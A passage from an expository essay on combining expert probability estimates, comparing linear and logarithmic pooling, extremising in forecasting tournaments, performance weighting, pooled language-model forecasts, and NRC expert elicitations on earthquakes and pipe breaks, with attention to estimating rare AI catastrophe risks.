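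They support this with a theorem from Raiffa (1968). The linear pool gives the same answer whether the analyst pools before or after updating on the evidence, if the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the evidence and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the test example, the first expert considered the result about five times as likely as the second did, so the weights move from 50% each to 83% and 17%. The weighted average of the experts' updated estimates, 90.9% and 9.2%, is then 77%.

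Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, objects much more strongly, calling the failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule" for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating. The disagreement is partly about what the weights mean. If they are the chances that each expert is right, they should change with the evidence, and 77% is the correct answer. If they are shares of influence that the panel agreed on because they seemed fair, there is no obvious reason to revise them after every test, and the linear pool's answer will depend on the order.

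### Is the logarithmic pool the only externally Bayesian rule?

De Carvalho and colleagues state, without giving conditions, that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. So does Huang (2025) in *LLM-Prior*, which proposes using language models to turn text into probability distributions and merging those distributions with the logarithmic pool. The original theorem, in Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), establishes uniqueness only "under certain regularity conditions". Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, then described all the externally Bayesian rules and gave the conditions under which they reduce to a geometric average.

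A simple exception shows why the conditions are necessary. Suppose two experts assess a yes/no question, and the analyst gives 80% of the weight to the more worried expert whenever their odds differ by more than a factor of ten, and equal weights otherwise. Shared evidence multiplies both experts' odds by the same amount, so it changes neither the ratio between their odds nor the weights. For the experts at 50% and 1%, this rule gives 28.5% before the test and 80% after it, whether the analyst pools or updates first. A cautious analyst can therefore give more weight to high estimates when the experts disagree widely and still have an externally Bayesian rule.

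Dietrich recovers uniqueness with a different set of conditions. There must be at least three outcomes, and every panel must leave at least one outcome that no expert rules out. The evidence may exclude outcomes, small changes in the experts' answers must produce only small changes in the pool, and if every expert considers all outcomes equally likely, the pool must give them equal probability. The only rules left are logarithmic pools with fixed weights that sum to one. Dietrich and List, discussing the earlier theorems, call the extra conditions technical and "arguably not independently compelling".

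### Why no rule can have both properties

Genest showed in another 1984 paper that two appealing requirements can together force a group to ignore every opinion except one. Elkin and Pettigrew derive the conflict between marginalisation and external Bayesianity in two steps. With three or more outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both marginalisation and unanimity preservation. Madansky (1964) proved that a linear pool with fixed weights is externally Bayesian for all possible answers only if one expert has all the weight. Otherwise, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterward only when the experts agree on how likely the evidence was or on how likely the hypothesis is once they have seen it.

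In the literature, a dictatorship is a rule that copies one expert. Elkin and Pettigrew note that it can be reasonable, for example when the head of an intelligence agency has read every report the other officers have seen. But an analyst with access to such a person would have little reason to convene a panel.

Dietrich also proves that no pooling formula can always account correctly for evidence that only some experts have. The pool should update twice if two experts privately receive separate pieces of evidence of equal strength, but only once if both read the same test result. The experts' final probabilities are the same in both cases, and a pooling formula uses only those probabilities, so it must give the same answer. The problem disappears if the list of outcomes includes the evidence itself, but few questionnaires could list every test result that might matter.

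### Events that the experts consider independent

Now suppose that biological and cyber catastrophes can both happen, and that two experts consider them independent. The first gives each a 10% chance and the second gives each 0.1%. The linear pool gives each 5.05%, so if they were still independent the chance of both would be 0.26%. The linear pool puts it at 0.50%. For two experts with weights w and 1 − w, the difference is

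P(both) − P(X)P(Y) = w(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their probabilities for the first event and y₁ and y₂ for the second. It is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree about at least one of the events, which is the theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew credit to Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983).

The order of pooling and multiplying therefore matters for a chain of events, as it did for a century of yearly risks. Suppose an attack requires three independent steps, and one expert gives each step a 50% chance while the other gives each 5%. Pooling the estimates for each step linearly and then multiplying gives 2.1%. Multiplying each expert's estimates first and then pooling the results linearly gives 6.3%.

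Razafindralambo and colleagues say the logarithmic pool preserves independence, whereas Dietrich and List, and Elkin and Pettigrew, say it does so only if one expert has all the weight. The answer depends on the list of outcomes. If the list contains only the four combinations of the two catastrophes happening or not, the pool gives each catastrophe a 1.04% chance and keeps them independent. But suppose the analyst splits "both happen" by which comes first, and one expert gives biology a 99% chance of coming first while the other gives it 1%. Because of the marginalisation problem, the probability of one catastrophe given the other then falls from 1.04% to 0.21%.

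Elkin and Pettigrew consider the loss of independence serious. They cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli (1996) that it exposes a group to a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Linear pooling alone can't do this, because bets priced from a single coherent distribution never guarantee a loss. The group would also have to price some bets as though the events were still independent.

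Dietrich and List reply that independence is worth preserving only when it reflects how the events are caused, not when it is a coincidence in the experts' numbers. The linear pool's correlation also makes sense, because if one catastrophe happens, the more worried expert looks more credible, so the other should seem more likely too.

### Which pool is closest to the experts?

Another way to choose a pooling rule is to find the distribution that differs least from the experts' own. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the average penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for using one distribution when another is correct. It is asymmetric, so the result depends on which distribution is treated as correct. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) shows that the linear pool is optimal for one direction and the logarithmic pool for the other.

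The linear pool minimises the average penalty for using the pool when each expert in turn is correct. This penalty is large if the pool gives a tiny probability to something an expert considers likely, so the linear pool keeps every expert's main worries. The logarithmic pool minimises the average penalty for using each expert's distribution when the pool is correct. This penalty is large if the pool gives a substantial probability to something an expert considers nearly impossible, so the logarithmic pool gives such outcomes little probability.

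For the experts at 1% and 20% in the first section, the average penalty in the first direction is 0.058 for the linear pool's 10.5% and 0.085 for the logarithmic pool's 4.8%. In the other direction, the penalties are 0.095 and 0.068, respectively. Huang cites minimum divergence as a strong justification for the logarithmic pool, but the linear pool also minimizes divergence, in the first direction. Someone mainly worried about missing a danger that one expert has noticed has more reason to use the first direction, and therefore the linear pool.

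Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, whatever the outcome, an equally weighted linear or logarithmic pool gives it a log probability at least as high as the average of the experts' log probabilities. In their family of pooling rules with an adjustable exponent, this guarantee holds for every exponent from 0 to 1 and can fail outside that range.

### Fairness, knowledge and sets of distributions

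Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to form a well-informed belief. It is fair because it follows the democratic idea that the group's opinion on an issue should depend on the members' opinions on that issue. Dietrich and List defend the logarithmic pool on epistemic grounds, because of how it handles evidence that everyone shares.

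In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) offer a Bayesian argument for linear pooling. They consider a decision maker who treats the experts' probabilities as evidence but has specified only what those probabilities should be on average. With one further consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads to a linear pool. That pool includes the decision maker's own prior probability as a term, so it isn't quite the average a panel would publish.

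Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the logarithmic pool in a similar way. As in the earlier example of the monster under one of three beds, their experts have evidence against different possibilities. They show that the logarithmic pool can match the belief of someone who had seen all the evidence, while the linear pool generally can't. The argument requires that the experts start from the same beliefs and are never wrong when they rule something out. These conditions are plausible for some laboratory tests, but much less plausible for forecasts of unprecedented disasters.

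All these results assume that the group needs a single distribution. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that it sometimes doesn't, and extend the theory to sets of distributions. Elkin and Pettigrew find that one set-valued rule has every property on their list. Keeping the experts' distributions as a set avoids the conflicts above, because an analyst can merge outcomes or update on evidence separately for each expert, and events that every expert considers independent remain so. But the set may not settle a decision. In the test example, its probabilities range from 1% to 50% before the result and from 9% to 91% afterwards, so a regulator with a limit of 20% still wouldn't know whether the system passes.

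## Which rule has predicted better?

In forecasting tournaments, where large crowds estimate the probabilities of political events, averaging on a log scale has usually beaten averaging the probabilities themselves. When small panels of specialists estimate uncertain quantities, the linear pool's wide distributions have matched the true values better than quantile averages have. Hardly any of this evidence involves probabilities near 1 in 10,000, so anyone applying it to AI catastrophes needs to know why each rule did well.

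### What would make each rule correct

Suppose two sources put the chance that a claim is true at 30% and 80%. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) use simulation to study how to combine such reports. They specify how the two reports arise, work out the correct combined probability, and check which formula gives it.

The linear pool, 55%, is correct if each report describes a different case and nobody knows which case applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is the average of the estimates for the two cities.

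Multiplying the odds gives 63%, which is correct if both sources start from a 50% prior and then see independent evidence. If two such sources both said 80%, the combined estimate would be 94%, because each has evidence that the other lacks. If the shared prior isn't 50%, the analyst must also divide by the prior odds to avoid counting the prior twice.

The logarithmic pool's 57% is correct if both sources repeat the same evidence, but two calibrated sources would then give the same number, and the linear pool would return it too. Overconfidence is a more useful case. Suppose the sources have independent evidence, but each reports twice the log odds that its evidence justifies. Averaging adds the two reports and divides by two, which cancels the doubling and leaves the sum of the justified log odds.

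The table shows the effect of using the wrong rule in these simulations. The figures are losses on the logarithmic score, in bits per question, compared with someone who knows the correct probability.

| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, 50% prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
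| Independent evidence, doubled log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

At a loss of 0.089 bits per question, a gambler who bet according to the linear pool in the second row would have about 54% as much money after ten questions as one who bet according to the correct probabilities. When there are two reports, the three rules always give probabilities on the same side of 50%, so a test that only counts correct yes/no calls can't distinguish them.

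The linear and logarithmic pools score within 0.02 bits of each other in every row, and wrongly multiplying the odds is a much bigger mistake than choosing the wrong pool. But this depends on the reports being moderate. In the second row, for instance, they all lie between 5% and 95%. If one expert says 10%, another says 0.01%, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the correct answer is 5%. The logarithmic pool gives 0.33%, which loses 0.13 bits, about 65 times the loss in the first row. If 0.33% is correct instead, the linear pool loses 0.056 bits.

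An analyst rarely knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, therefore study how badly a rule for combining two experts' forecasts can do. They measure how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who has seen all the evidence. If the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying state of the world is fixed, a weighted sum of log odds keeps this excess error to at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. If the evidence can be related in any way, the best possible guarantee is 0.25, which an analyst can get by always answering 50%.

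For example, suppose an event happens if two coin tosses match, and each expert has seen a different toss. Both experts say 50%. Together they know whether the event happened, but no formula can recover that from their probabilities.

### Calibrated experts and overconfident ones

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that if calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, their linear pool is not calibrated. Suppose two experts have independent evidence, a 50% prior, and an 80% chance of being right. When both say 80%, the linear pool is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. When both say 20%, the pool is 20%, but the event happens 6% of the time.

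The general argument is short. Let q be the linear pool, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because each expert is calibrated, the average of pᵢY over many questions equals the average of pᵢ². Adding these up with the experts' weights gives

average of q(Y − q) = average of Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q)².

The right-hand side measures how much the experts disagree, as does the second term in the linear pool's variance. The left-hand side would be zero if the pool were calibrated, but it is positive whenever the experts disagree. So events tend to happen more often than the pool predicts when its estimate is high, and less often when its estimate is low. The pool's estimates are too close to the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. The argument holds however much evidence the experts share.

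For a continuous quantity, the pooled distribution is too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) studies several corrections, including linear pools with an adjusted spread.

These results assume that the experts are calibrated, but specialists often give ranges that are too narrow. The linear pool's extra width can then cancel some of their overconfidence. The pool adds the disagreement term to the experts' average stated variance, whereas the term should be subtracted if the experts are calibrated. The pool's variance is therefore right when the experts' average squared error exceeds their average stated variance by twice the disagreement term. For example, if each expert states a standard deviation of 1 and the disagreement term is 0.5, the linear pool has the right variance when the experts' root-mean-square error is about 1.4. If their errors are larger,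 even the linear pool is too narrow.

### Log odds and extremising in forecasting tournaments

Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50%. The usual formula turns p into

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84% and 10% becomes 1.2%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this might help. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose best estimate should be 99% can err upward by at most one percentage point but downward by as many as 99, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median avoids this pull, and averaging the log odds arguably does too.

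The other reason is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. If many people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. Neither averaging log odds nor taking the median fixes this. Baron and colleagues point out that the forecasters aren't making a mistake, since each may be perfectly calibrated.

Their data come from the first year of a tournament in which 1,973 people forecast international events. For 80 questions with two possible answers, they looked for the exponent that gave the lowest, and so best, Brier score, which measures the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. They grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question.

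| Forecasters and pool | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The mean needs more extremising than the median. Forecasts from the less expert group, who presumably knew they were missing more information, need more extremising than the experts' forecasts.

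The size of the improvement is less certain, because Baron and colleagues chose each exponent using the same questions on which they scored it. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, whose average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremising makes such forecasts worse, so leaving out that question favours extremising. But the best exponents barely changed when they dropped other questions one at a time.

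*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that works with log odds from the start and fits a single parameter. On forecasts from more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, the method beat several widely used alternatives. Baron and colleagues also found that averaging log odds seemed to do slightly better than averaging probabilities and then extremising the result.

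A later study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), uses four years of data from the same tournament series to separate the effects of aggregation on random noise, systematic bias and lack of information. For untrained forecasters 30 days before the outcome, averaging probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, but greater bias and less information worsened it by 0.02. Averaging on the probit scale, which like the log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, removed almost all of the added bias.

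A Bayesian formula was the most accurate of those that needed no track record. It estimates how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from separate information, and usually extremises the probit average. But it did worse than the plain probit average when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their remaining differences were mostly noise, and the formula treated some of that noise as separate information.

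The simulations by Tammet and colleagues show the same dependence on shared evidence. For two calibrated sources, the best exponent is 2 if their evidence is independent and 1, meaning no extremising, if it is identical. When the sources shared one observation and each had one of its own, the best fixed exponent was 1.2, but it still lost 0.044 bits per question because the right correction varied from question to question.

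### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

For continuous quantities, the main tests have produced conflicting results. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the linear pool with quantile averaging on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better, both when the linear pool's distribution was too wide and when it was too narrow.

Cooke's data come from panels much more like those used in risk analysis. In 49 studies, specialists also answered test questions from their own fields, and Cooke checked how often the true values fell in each part of the combined distributions. The quantile average failed this check at the 5% level in 28 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in only two. Economists forecasting next year's inflation see much the same data and get regular feedback, so they are probably less overconfident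 and have less need for the linear pool's extra width.

Some forecasts sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub were far out of line with the reported data. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Ray and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend an equally weighted median of the teams' forecasts. On a panel of experts on catastrophes, though, an expert whose estimate is far from the others' may be right.

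### Weights from past performance

A panel can also try to give the better experts more influence. Cooke's classical model, the best-known method, asks experts for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles on test questions whose answers the analyst knows. For a calibrated expert, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by another for how concentrated the expert's distributions are and uses the products as weights in a linear pool, often giving zero weight to experts below a cutoff.

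Overconfident experts get much lower calibration scores. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and five true values fall between the expert's 5th percentile and median, four between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. The usual formula gives this expert a calibration score of 0.68. A second expert's ranges miss five of the ten true values, with three below the 5th percentile and two above the 95th. Two of the others fall between the 5th percentile and the median, and three between the median and the 95th. This expert scores 0.014. The first expert therefore gets almost 50 times as much weight, unless the second gives much narrower distributions.

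Early comparisons favoured performance weights, but many tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested them on held-out questions and no longer found a reliable advantage over equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, replied with 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of them, on an index that multiplies calibration by concentration.

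However, the performance-weighted pools were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the held-back questions. They scored better overall because their distributions were much more concentrated. This helps someone who wants a precise estimate, but a narrower and less well calibrated distribution may not be an improvement for someone worried about the upper tail.

Signs of quality that are easier to obtain can also help. Baron and colleagues got better Brier scores when they weighted forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question and gave the lowest ratings no weight. In the COVID-19 forecasts, Ray and colleagues found that weighting teams by past performance could help when some teams had consistently performed well, but the teams' relative performance often changed over time.

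### Pools of language-model forecasts

Language models can answer thousands of questions, so they allow much larger tests. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events that researchers score as the answers become known. They divided the models into 16 overlapping groups, with more than 1,000 questions shared by the models in each group. Within each group, they paired models that were weaker than the best one and tested whether pooling the two could match it. The table covers all 1,121 pairs.

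| Pool of two weaker models | Matched or beat the group's best model | Came within 5% of its Brier score | At least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear, fitted coefficients | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log odds, fitted coefficients | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the two pools perform similarly. Fitting the coefficients to earlier answers makes much more difference, and it improves the linear pool more. The fitted linear pools also had lower calibration error than the best model in 69% of pairs, compared with 26% for the fitted log-odds pools.

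The linear pool's advantage doesn't show that probabilities are the better scale for averaging, because part of it may come from correcting a bias the models share. The linear coefficients don't have to sum to one. If they sum to 0.8, two forecasts of 50% combine to give 40%, which helps if both models tend to overestimate how often things happen. The log-odds version would leave that forecast at 50%, since it can only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. Peng and colleagues also split the questions at random, so the fitted coefficients haven't been tested on a later period.

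Adding more models helped only a little, probably because the models make similar mistakes. The fitted linear pools matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups with two members, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. Peng and colleagues report that Aitchison and colleagues (2026) found the most advanced models' forecasts were often highly correlated, while somewhat weaker but more varied models added useful information. Peng and colleagues also cite a test by Douven (2026) with fifteen models, in which logistic regression and neural networks trained to combine the forecasts beat the classical pools.

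### Do these results apply to AI catastrophes?

Satopää and colleagues used tournament questions that were open for at most 180 days, and changed forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 to 1% and 99%. A forecaster who entered zero to mean "one in a million" therefore counts the same as one who meant "one in a hundred". This removes the extreme judgments on which the linear and logarithmic pools differ most, though it makes little difference to a test about elections.

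They would hardly affect the Brier score anyway. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the pooled estimate is 1 in 100, the expected score is worse by only 0.0001, about 1/500 of the gain from averaging in the tournament data. The opposite error, estimating 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 100, worsens the score by exactly the same amount. As Tammet and colleagues explain, the Brier score gives equal weight to errors at every decision threshold, whereas the logarithmic score gives more weight to errors at thresholds near 0 and 1. In this example, the expected logarithmic score is worse by 0.014 bits for the overestimate and 0.052 bits for the underestimate.

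A better scoring rule doesn't make up for a lack of outcomes, though. Ruling out a frequency of 1 in 1,000 or higher at the usual 5% level would take about 3,000 independent questions in which the event never happened. There aren't 3,000 comparable chances of an AI catastrophe to observe, and nobody wants a low estimate to be refuted by a catastrophe.

The exponents fitted in tournaments should not be used on catastrophe estimates. Extremising assumes that forecasters without evidence would start from 50%, which is reasonable for many tournament questions but not for rare disasters. Suppose two experts have independent evidence and both give a catastrophe a 1% chance. Multiplying their odds as though the prior were 50% gives 0.01%. But if both started from a prior of 1 in 1,000, each has found evidence that the risk is ten times higher than usual, and the correct answer is about 9%. If they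 started from 10%, both have found reassuring evidence, and the correct answer is 0.09%. The last two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred only because of the prior, which most questionnaires don't record.

For the same reason, Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem doesn't support preferring the logarithmic pool's lower figure. The theorem implies that a linear pool of calibrated experts is too close to the base rate. The linear pool for the earlier panel of four was 2.8%, so if the base rate is 0.1%, correcting the pool would raise it.

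The case for averaging log odds is harder to judge. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, and two experts miss it by a factor of ten in opposite directions, giving 1% and 0.01%. The linear pool is about 0.5%, five times too high, while the logarithmic pool is almost exactly 0.1%. The distortion that Baron and colleagues describe could therefore be worse for rare events than for elections. But their argument relies on errors being symmetric in log odds, which they assume because it is convenient and plausible. Nobody has shown that experts on AI risk err this way. If one of the two experts understands the danger better and the analyst can't tell which, 0.5% is the right answer.

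Performance weights have a similar problem. Test questions about AI benchmarks or cyberattacks can show that an expert's ranges are consistently too narrow, but ten or twenty answers can't show whether that expert's "1 in 10,000" is more reliable than a colleague's "1 in 100". Skill at predicting next year's benchmarks may also have little to do with judging the risk of a catastrophe.

The findings about shared evidence are better supported because they rest on arithmetic as well as tournament data. A panel whose members have read the same papers and discussed their answers resembles the teams in the tournament, so an analyst should not multiply their odds or treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Cooke's results on overconfidence also seem likely to apply to estimates of catastrophic risk, since experts who get no feedback on catastrophes have little chance to learn that their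 ranges are too narrow.

Epidemiologists have also had to choose a rule without outcomes to test it against, because some of their projections assume policies that governments never adopt. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend the linear pool when disagreement between models reflects real uncertainty about the world, because it preserves that disagreement. They recommend quantile averaging, which removes the disagreement, when it is more like sampling error around a common answer. Experts who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 0.01% usually have different accounts of how AI will develop, so their disagreement looks much more like uncertainty about the world than sampling error.

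## What happened when nuclear regulators had to choose?

US nuclear regulators have had to combine very different expert estimates of rare events at least twice, for earthquakes in the 1980s and for pipe breaks in the 2000s. Both times, one or two experts had a large effect on the mean.

### Two earthquake studies

Of the two earthquake hazard studies mentioned earlier, the one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) produced higher means than the one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. Both studies averaged probability distributions, so the choice of pooling rule doesn't explain the gap.

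Much of the difference between the two studies came from one of the five experts Livermore consulted on ground motion, meaning how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. This expert predicted much stronger shaking than the others. The Department of Energy left the expert's input, labelled LLNL-AE5, out of one of its Savannah River plots. As in the earlier panel of four, one high estimate can supply most of a linear pool's mean, but it moves the median much less. The two studies' medians were closer together than their means, and the NRC's 1997 guidance on siting new reactors used the median hazard as its reference.

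In the early 1990s, Livermore revised its questions and asked its panel again, which closed most of the gap between its mean hazards and EPRI's. The pooling formula contributed little to this improvement.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI also sponsored a committee of seven specialists to work out how such studies should be run. Its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (NUREG/CR-6372), attributed the disagreement more to procedure than to geology. For the most contentious questions, it recommended putting one person or a small team, the "technical facilitator/integrator", in charge of both the experts' debate and the final distribution. That distribution should represent the views of the whole informed community, so the integrator may depart from equal weights. On a panel of five, equal weights would give a fifth of the total to an expert whose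 view hardly anyone else in the field shares.

### Twelve experts on pipe breaks

The second case began with a rule that a reactor's emergency cooling system must cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying its coolant. Engineers consider such a break extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to offer plants an alternative in which the full requirements applied only to breaks up to a smaller "transition break size". The commissioners told their staff to base that size on expert estimates of how often pipes break. It could be the break size with a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, according to *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

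The NRC published the results in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829). The analysts turned to experts because only the smallest category of break had ever occurred, and because computer models of cracking covered only some of the ways a pipe can fail. They listed 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12. The panel included people from reactor vendors, consultancies, a US national laboratory and the Swedish nuclear regulator, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience.

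After a trial run with NRC staff in 2002, the elicitation had five main steps:

1. The panel met for three days in February 2003 to define the problem. It also practised on questions with known answers, such as how many American men were 65 or older. The participants' 90% ranges contained the right answer 82% of the time on that question and between 61% and 72% of the time on three sets of questions about chronic disease.
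2. A few panellists calculated break frequencies for some precisely defined pipes, called base cases. Some worked from operating records and others from models of how cracks grow.
3. Each panellist compared other pipes and components with a base case, giving a median ratio and 5% and 95% bounds. The analysts asked for ratios because they are easier to judge than tiny absolute frequencies.
4. Each panellist then spent a day with a team of NRC staff and contractors, explaining the reasons for every answer, and revised the answers afterwards.
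5. The analysts calculated total break frequencies for each panellist and presented them to the group. Panellists could change their answers again before the analysts combined them.

The analysts produced separate estimates for the two types of US reactor, boiling-water and pressurised-water, and for six sizes of break. Panellists answered only the questions they felt qualified to answer, so the pressurised-water estimates are based on nine people's answers.

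For the baseline, the analysts took the geometric mean of the panellists' medians, then of their 95th percentiles, and so on. This is quantile averaging on a log scale, and it gives every panellist the same influence, unlike the logarithmic pool. The difference could have been large here, because some panellists' 90% ranges for the biggest breaks in pressurised-water reactors covered about two powers of ten and others' covered more than four. If their distributions were lognormal, a panellist with half another's spread would have had four times as much influence on the logarithmic pool's centre.

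The baseline "mean" is likewise the geometric mean of the panellists' means, so it isn't strictly the mean of any one distribution. This mattered little, because the result changed by less than 40% when the analysts calculated a mean from the combined percentiles instead.

### One panel, three answers

The analysts also tried other ways of combining the same answers, including a linear pool, which the NRC calls a mixture distribution. The table shows three results for breaks at least 7 inches across in boiling-water reactors, in events per million years of operation. The criterion of 1 in 100,000 equals 10 on this scale.

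| Method | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of each percentile (baseline) | 0.13 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 22 |
| Linear pool | 0.048 | 1.3 | 260 | 650 |
| Arithmetic mean of each percentile | 1.6 | 52 | 260 | 1,000 |

The linear pool has a lower median than the baseline but a mean 42 times as high. The third row, ordinary quantile averaging, has the same mean as the linear pool but a median 40 times higher, so "we took the arithmetic average" could describe either estimate.

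The next table shows the linear pool's figures divided by the baseline's for all six break sizes. Where two sizes appear, the first is for boiling-water reactors.

| Minimum break size (inches) | Boiling-water: median | Mean | 95th percentile | Pressurised-water: median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1⅞ / 1⅝ | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
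| 3¼ / 3 | 0.7 | 14 | 10 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 42 | 30 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 18 / 14 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 41 / 31 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 26 | 42 |

The medians are within a factor of two of each other in eleven of the twelve cases. The means and 95th percentiles differ much more, and the NRC traces the largest gaps to one or two people.

For the 7-inch boiling-water break, that person was Panellist C. The panel largely agreed that corrosion cracking was a serious concern in the big recirculation pipes, which circulate water through the reactor. Most panellists thought it far more likely to cause a small break than a large one, but Panellist C thought the two almost equally likely. C's median for breaks of 7 inches or more was over 1,700 times the lowest panellist's, and higher than many colleagues' 95th percentiles. C's answer reflected a specific disagreement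 about how cracks grow, so it would be wrong to treat it as a random error.

Panellists A and C raised the mean for the largest pressurised-water breaks. A's median was unusually high, while C gave an ordinary median but was so uncertain that a long upper tail pulled the mean up. Panellist J's 95th percentile was below everyone else's 5th. The baseline was fairly robust to all three panellists' answers. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before taking the geometric mean usually changed the pressurised-water results by less than a factor of two.

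### Which break size met the criterion?

At 7 inches in a boiling-water reactor, the criterion of 10 events per million years lies between the baseline mean of 6.2 and the linear pool's mean of 260. A regulator could therefore have set the transition size at 7 inches using the baseline but not using the linear pool. This is the only one of the twelve cases in which the two means fall on opposite sides of the criterion.

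The baseline's pass was also uncertain. The NRC measured the panel's diversity with 95% confidence intervals, and for this size of break the top of the interval was about 30 times the bottom. An interval that wide, centred on 6.2, runs from roughly 1 to 34, which includes the criterion.

The staff had to choose a size, so it helps to turn the question around and ask how large a break must be before its mean frequency falls to 1 in 100,000. Drawing straight lines between the estimates on logarithmic scales gives the following approximate sizes:

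| Reactor type | Baseline | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water | 5 inches | 15 inches |
| Pressurised-water | 3 inches | 6 inches |

The staff chose sizes above all four. The NRC's 2005 proposed rule set the transition size by the dimensions of particular pipes, about 20 inches for boiling-water reactors and 14 inches for pressurised-water reactors. The NRC explains that the staff considered all the sensitivity studies as well as the main estimates.

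The regulators had other reasons for caution. The panel had left out earthquakes, severe water hammer, dropped loads and changes in how plants operate, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had warned that decision makers would need to add some conservatism to compensate. Using actual pipes also made physical sense, because most panellists thought a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to develop a hole of the same size.

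At the proposed break sizes, the mean frequency is below 1 in 100,000 under either method, so the staff didn't have to decide which was right. But the proposal relaxed the rule less than the baseline would have allowed. The staff could make this compromise because break size is adjustable. A regulator who must either approve or refuse an activity has no equivalent option.

### The dispute over the geometric mean

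The analysts' main argument for the geometric mean was that the panel had no systematic bias. They treated each panellist's estimate as the true frequency multiplied by an error that was equally likely to make it too high or too low. Averaging the estimates on a log scale then cancels the errors. The analysts also wanted a figure near the middle of the panel's estimates. They cited a 1986 textbook by von Winterfeldt and Edwards, which recommends averaging probabilities in general but averaging log odds when the probabilities are very low.

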